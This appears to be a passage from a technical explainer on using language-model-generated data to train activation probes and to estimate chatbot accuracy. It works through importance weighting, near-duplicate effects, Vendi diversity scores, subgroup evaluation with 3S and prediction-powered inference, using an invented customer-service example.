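Developers often hope that a better prompt or several generators will add the missing variety. Kirch and colleagues (2026), whose work Checkervarty cites, found that the effect of the generation strategy depends heavily on the behaviour. The strategy mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

Checkervarty's results are also evidence against a single best recipe. Detailed prompts raised the AUROC for instruction by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators, but hardly helped with harmful replies. Combining short sets from all four generators raised the average AUROC for high-stakes to 0.94, from 0.84 with one generator, but for instruction the combined set did worse than Llama's conversations alone on four of the six distributions. The best generator also depended on the concept and the amount of data.

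Naming a missing kind of conversation in the prompt doesn't guarantee good examples of it. In one test, the generator wrote 600 conversations from a short prompt describing a single evaluation distribution. On four of the 14 distributions, a probe trained on these conversations did worse than one trained on the mixed set from the detailed prompt, because the short description left out a detail that the label depended on. For one harmful-reply dataset, conversations written for a different distribution worked better than those written for it.

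McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 labelled real examples from the outside datasets clearly improved their probes trained on synthetic conversations. Probes trained on both synthetic and real data also beat those trained only on real data, even when there were 256 real examples.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced the same problem when they developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on kinds of input that were missing from the training data, and found that broad generalisation required both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. They also trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and used separate validation data to choose a version. Another version often did much better on the final tests. They think a better mix of validation data might have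 helped them choose a version closer to the best one.

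## Measuring and correcting the error of a generated test

In this invented example, a company uses test messages written by a language model to measure how often its chatbot handles customers' messages correctly. Customers send four kinds of message. The generator writes all four, but in the shares that sharpening produced in the earlier section on generators, so the most common kind appears too often.

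| Kind of message | Real share | Generated share | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 50% | 68.5% | 99% |
| Refund request | 30% | 24.7% | 95% |
| Two problems at once | 15% | 6.2% | 70% |
| Mixed languages | 5% | 0.7% | 40% |

The chatbot's true accuracy is

0.50 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 90.5%.

With the generated shares, before rounding, accuracy is about 95.8%. The company therefore expects 4.2% of messages to go wrong when the real figure is 9.5%, so the test understates the failure rate by more than half.

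With 1,000 generated messages, the usual 95% interval runs from about 94.6% to 97.1%, and with 100,000 it runs from 95.7% to 95.9%. As with the generated mug pictures, a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

To detect the gap directly, the company could have people grade the chatbot's answers to some real messages. Grading answers to about 270 real messages would give it an 80% chance of finding a significant difference from the results on the 1,000 generated messages.

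### Weighting the results by real shares

If the company knows the real shares, it can correct for them with *importance weights*. Each result gets the weight P/Q, the real share of its kind divided by the generated share. The weights are 0.73 for simple questions, 1.22 for refund requests, 2.43 for messages with two problems and 7.3 for mixed languages. This works because

E_Q[(P/Q) × s] = E_P[s],

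so the weighted average is centred on 90.5%.

The correction makes the result less precise. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 685 for the 1,000 messages. This formula looks only at the weights, and here it is too optimistic because failures are concentrated in the kinds with the largest weights. If the company calculates a pass rate for each kind and averages these using the real shares, the standard error is about 1.4 points. About 460 randomly chosen real messages would be just as precise. Nearly half of the variance comes from the mixed-language messages, of which the test contains only about seven.

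Weighting can't help with a kind of message that the generator never writes. If the test has no mixed-language messages, the other three kinds contribute 88.5 points to the accuracy, and the missing kind could add anything from 0 to 5. The company can say only that the accuracy is between 88.5% and 93.5%, and even this requires knowing that the missing kind makes up 5% of real messages.

The weights also don't correct for differences between generated and real messages of the same kind. If the generator's mixed-language messages are easier than real ones and the chatbot passes 70% of them, the weighted result is 1.5 points too high. In principle, each message could have its own weight, but nobody knows how likely customers are to write any particular message.

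### Near-duplicates

A generated test can have the right shares and still contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose the 1,000 messages consist of 50 groups of 20, and the messages in a group differ only in names and small details. If the chatbot gets one of them right, it will probably get the others right too. Let the correlation between results in the same group be 0.5. For groups of size m with correlation ρ, the standard formula from survey statistics gives

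n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95.

The 1,000 messages are therefore about as informative as 95 independent ones. The interval around 95.8% should run from roughly 92% to almost 100%. If the company ignored the groups, it would underestimate its uncertainty by a factor of more than three.

Writing more versions of the same 50 messages barely increases the test's effective size. With 200 versions of each, the test has 10,000 messages but an effective size of only 99.5, and adding more versions can never raise it above 100. Using 200 groups of five versions would keep the test at its original 1,000 messages and be equivalent to about 333 independent ones.

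Near-duplicates make the result less certain but, unlike wrong shares, don't shift its expected value. A tester can account for the added uncertainty by resampling whole groups of near-duplicates when calculating the confidence interval. The added uncertainty depends on how similar the results are, so two messages with nearly the same wording count as almost independent if the chatbot often passes one and fails the other.

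### What a diversity score measures

A tester who doesn't know the real shares might check whether the test messages are varied. A popular measure is the one that Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*. The tester chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common. The similarities of all pairs among n items form an n × n matrix. After dividing this matrix by n, its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ add up to 1, and the Vendi score is

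exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The result is an "effective number" of different items. It equals n if no two items have anything in common and 1 if all are identical. Exact copies count as a single item with a larger share, so copying every message 20 times leaves the score unchanged.

If we treat messages of the same kind as identical and messages of different kinds as completely different, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the four kinds. We can then compare the score with the accuracy each test set would give without weights.

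| Test set | Vendi score | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated shares | 2.25 | 95.8% |
| Real shares | 3.13 | 90.5% |
| Real shares in reverse order | 3.13 | 60.2% |
| Equal shares | 4.00 | 76.0% |

The generated messages are less varied than the real ones, so in this case the score correctly indicates a problem. But a set with 5% simple questions and 50% mixed-language messages has the same score as a set with the real shares, and it underestimates accuracy by 30 points. The most varied set also gives the wrong accuracy, because it contains five times too many mixed-language messages.

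The score needs no reference data, which Friedman and Dieng present as an advantage, and they advise using it alongside a measure of quality. Without a reference, though, it can't measure coverage of the target distribution, so four kinds of message that no customer ever sends would also score 4.

The choice of diversity measure matters too. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separately varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88.

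No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a higher score doesn't show which has changed. The average distance between pairs, which many studies use, did worse than several alternatives. Results also depended on the *embedding model*, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers for comparison. The measures could not track variety of meaning when they used a model built to recognise writing style.

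### Choosing what to generate

The company can list the kinds of message and ask for 250 of each, instead of correcting the shares afterwards. If it knows the real shares, the standard error of the corrected accuracy falls to 0.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 randomly chosen real messages. The error is lower because the test has more messages of the kinds on which the chatbot's results are least predictable.

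Checkervarty's detailed prompt used a similar design to generate training data for activation probes. It numbered the kinds of conversation and assigned each request the next kind in turn, so the prompt, rather than the generator, determined how often each kind appeared. But the design depends on which kinds are listed, and the generator may still write a very typical example of each.

If the company doesn't know the shares, it can estimate them from a small real sample. If it sorts 100 real messages by kind and combines the shares with the pass rates from 250 generated messages of each kind, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 points from testing the chatbot on those 100 real messages alone. The improvement is real only if generated messages of each kind are as difficult as real ones. The company can partly check this by testing the chatbot on the 100 real messages,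 but only about five of them will be in mixed languages.

Another design bases each generated input on a real one, for example by asking for a new message similar to a particular customer's. This preserves the real share of each kind of message without requiring a list of kinds, and includes kinds that nobody thought to list. But a sample of 100 real messages has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of them. The design can also produce near-duplicates. If the company generates ten messages from each of the 100, and results for messages based on the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size of the 1,000 generated messages is only about 180.

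The right anchors depend on what the test is for. Majurski and Matuszek anchor their questions to sections of documents, which spreads them over the text. How often a topic comes up then depends on how many sections discuss it, which may differ greatly from how often people ask about it. Their generated multiple-choice tests ranked models much as human-written ones did, but the correlation between accuracy scores on the two kinds of test was only 0.74.

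A small real sample can also improve the generator itself. Without correction, even a generator that reproduces its training data perfectly will reproduce the gaps in that data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a method that compares a large biased dataset with a small unbiased one and gives underrepresented examples more weight during the generator's training. The method doesn't require group labels.

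Whichever design the company chooses, it should report the result for each kind as well as the total. Another business that receives the four kinds in shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% could then calculate that the same chatbot would handle only about 80% of its messages correctly. It couldn't calculate this from the 90.5% total alone. Each pass rate also needs its own confidence interval. If the chatbot handles three of seven mixed-language messages correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 82%, whereas with 250 messages and a pass rate of 40% it would be about 6 points either way.

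### When synthetic data helps with small groups

So far, the company has used a general language model that has no information about its customers. Synthetic test data can work better when researchers train the generator on real data from the population they care about. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) studies this with tables of personal or medical records. Its method, 3S, trains a generator on the real test set, generates many records for a small group, and measures a classifier's accuracy on those records.

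This could help even though the generator learns only from the test set, because it can learn relationships from all the records and apply them to a group with few of its own. For example, if education and income are related in much the same way in every ethnic group, the generator doesn't have to learn that relationship from the smallest group's few records alone.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested 3S on five medical and financial datasets. They used 8,400 records to train the classifier, 2,100 to test it and train the generator, and 19,600 to measure the accuracy that the tests were meant to estimate. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real test set.

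Small samples alone cannot explain the 20.3-point error. The researchers left out combinations with fewer than 100 records, and with 100 independent records, chance would cause an average error of at most about 4 points in a measured accuracy. The comparison may therefore exaggerate the benefit, and an error of 11.9 points is still large.

The error depended heavily on the generator. In a comparison on census data, the researchers' usual generator, CTGAN, gave errors of 0.3 points for the largest racial group, 1 to 3 points for three of the four smaller groups, and 17.6 points for the remaining one. The errors were 16 to 27 points with a second type of generator and 24 to 38 with a third. For the largest group, which made up 86% of the data, both of these were much worse than using the real records. All three generators were trained with the same settings, which may not have suited the second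 and third. The researchers chose between generators by comparing their output with held-out real records, so a tester needs some real data for that step too.

3S offers no improvement when a group has plenty of real records. When a group has fewer than ten, the uncertainty is so large that the researchers advise collecting more data. They estimate this uncertainty by training several generators and comparing the results, but that can miss an error that all the generators share.

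The method can also predict accuracy in a different population. Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers and a generator on American prostate cancer records, then generated records that matched the distribution of a few characteristics among British patients. The average error in predicted accuracy was 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted American test set and 18.0 when they resampled the American records to match. The method assumes that patients with the same values for those characteristics are otherwise similar in both countries. This assumption failed when the researchers used only one characteristic.

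Later studies have tried the idea on other kinds of medical data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a COVID classifier on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of synthetic ones with matching demographics. Its F1 score was 0.025 lower on the synthetic slices, so the generated test slightly underestimated the classifier's performance. About half of the gap disappeared when the researchers used real validation data to choose the score above which the classifier reports COVID. The usefulness of the synthetic slices for individual groups depended on group size.

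*Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) shows how to check whether synthetic data helps. It splits a group's real records into a large part, used as the reference, and a small part that imitates a scarce test set. It then compares the small real sample and a large synthetic sample by how far each is from the reference. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) combines a few labelled real examples with synthetic ones, which it chooses using theoretical limits on the error. On simulated and tabular data, this method estimated performance better than the methods it was compared with.

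### Correcting machine-made grades

Human grading is expensive, so the company might have a second language model grade the chatbot's answers. The grader will make mistakes, but there is a reliable way to correct for them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set with only machine labels and a small set with both human and machine labels. For an average, their estimate is

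(average machine label in the large set) − (average of machine label minus human label in the small set).

Suppose the grader passes 94% of the chatbot's answers to 10,000 real messages. On another 200 real messages, it passes 187 answers and people pass 180, so its pass rate is 3.5 points too high. The corrected accuracy is 94 − 3.5 = 90.5%. If the grader's and the people's grades differ on nine of the 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.9 points, compared with ±4.2 points for the 200 human grades alone.

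In one of the paper's applications, the researchers tested whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. If the machine labels are poor, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to set how much weight the machine labels get.

None of this corrects the choice of inputs. The method assumes that the large and small sets both come from the distribution the conclusion is about. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the model's role is to label existing observations. If the generator writes all the messages in both sets, the human grades correct the grader's leniency, and the estimate is centred on 95.8%, which is right for the generated messages but wrong for customers. If only the large set is generated and the small set is real, even a perfect grader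 gives 95.8%, because there are no grading errors to subtract.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover cases where inputs occur at different frequencies in the labelled set and the target distribution. Their extension uses the same kind of weights as before and has the same requirements. The tester must know the weights, the labelled set must be able to contain every kind of input in the target distribution, and a given input must have the same chance of each outcome in both.

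*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) argues that valid conclusions from synthetic data require either assuming or learning how it relates to real data. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) uses a small real dataset as a safeguard. Its method takes advantage of synthetic data when it helps and limits the rate of false conclusions even when the data's quality is unknown.

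Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, learn the relationship by anchoring. They have GPT-4o write one synthetic counterpart for every real text, including those that people haven't labelled. For a simple average, their method amounts roughly to

(average human label) + b × (average for all counterparts − average for counterparts of the labelled texts).

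An error that affects all the synthetic texts appears in both averages in the second bracket, so it cancels. The number b depends on how well a counterpart predicts the human label of its original, and is close to zero if the counterparts are uninformative. Poor synthetic data therefore makes the method less useful, but doesn't bias it if there is enough data.

Byun and colleagues applied the method to questions such as whether expressions of uncertainty make an online request seem more polite. With few human labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by more than half, while estimates from the synthetic texts alone were badly biased. The company could use the same approach if it had a random sample of real messages to correct the estimate from the generated ones, but with very few human grades the interval might be too narrow.
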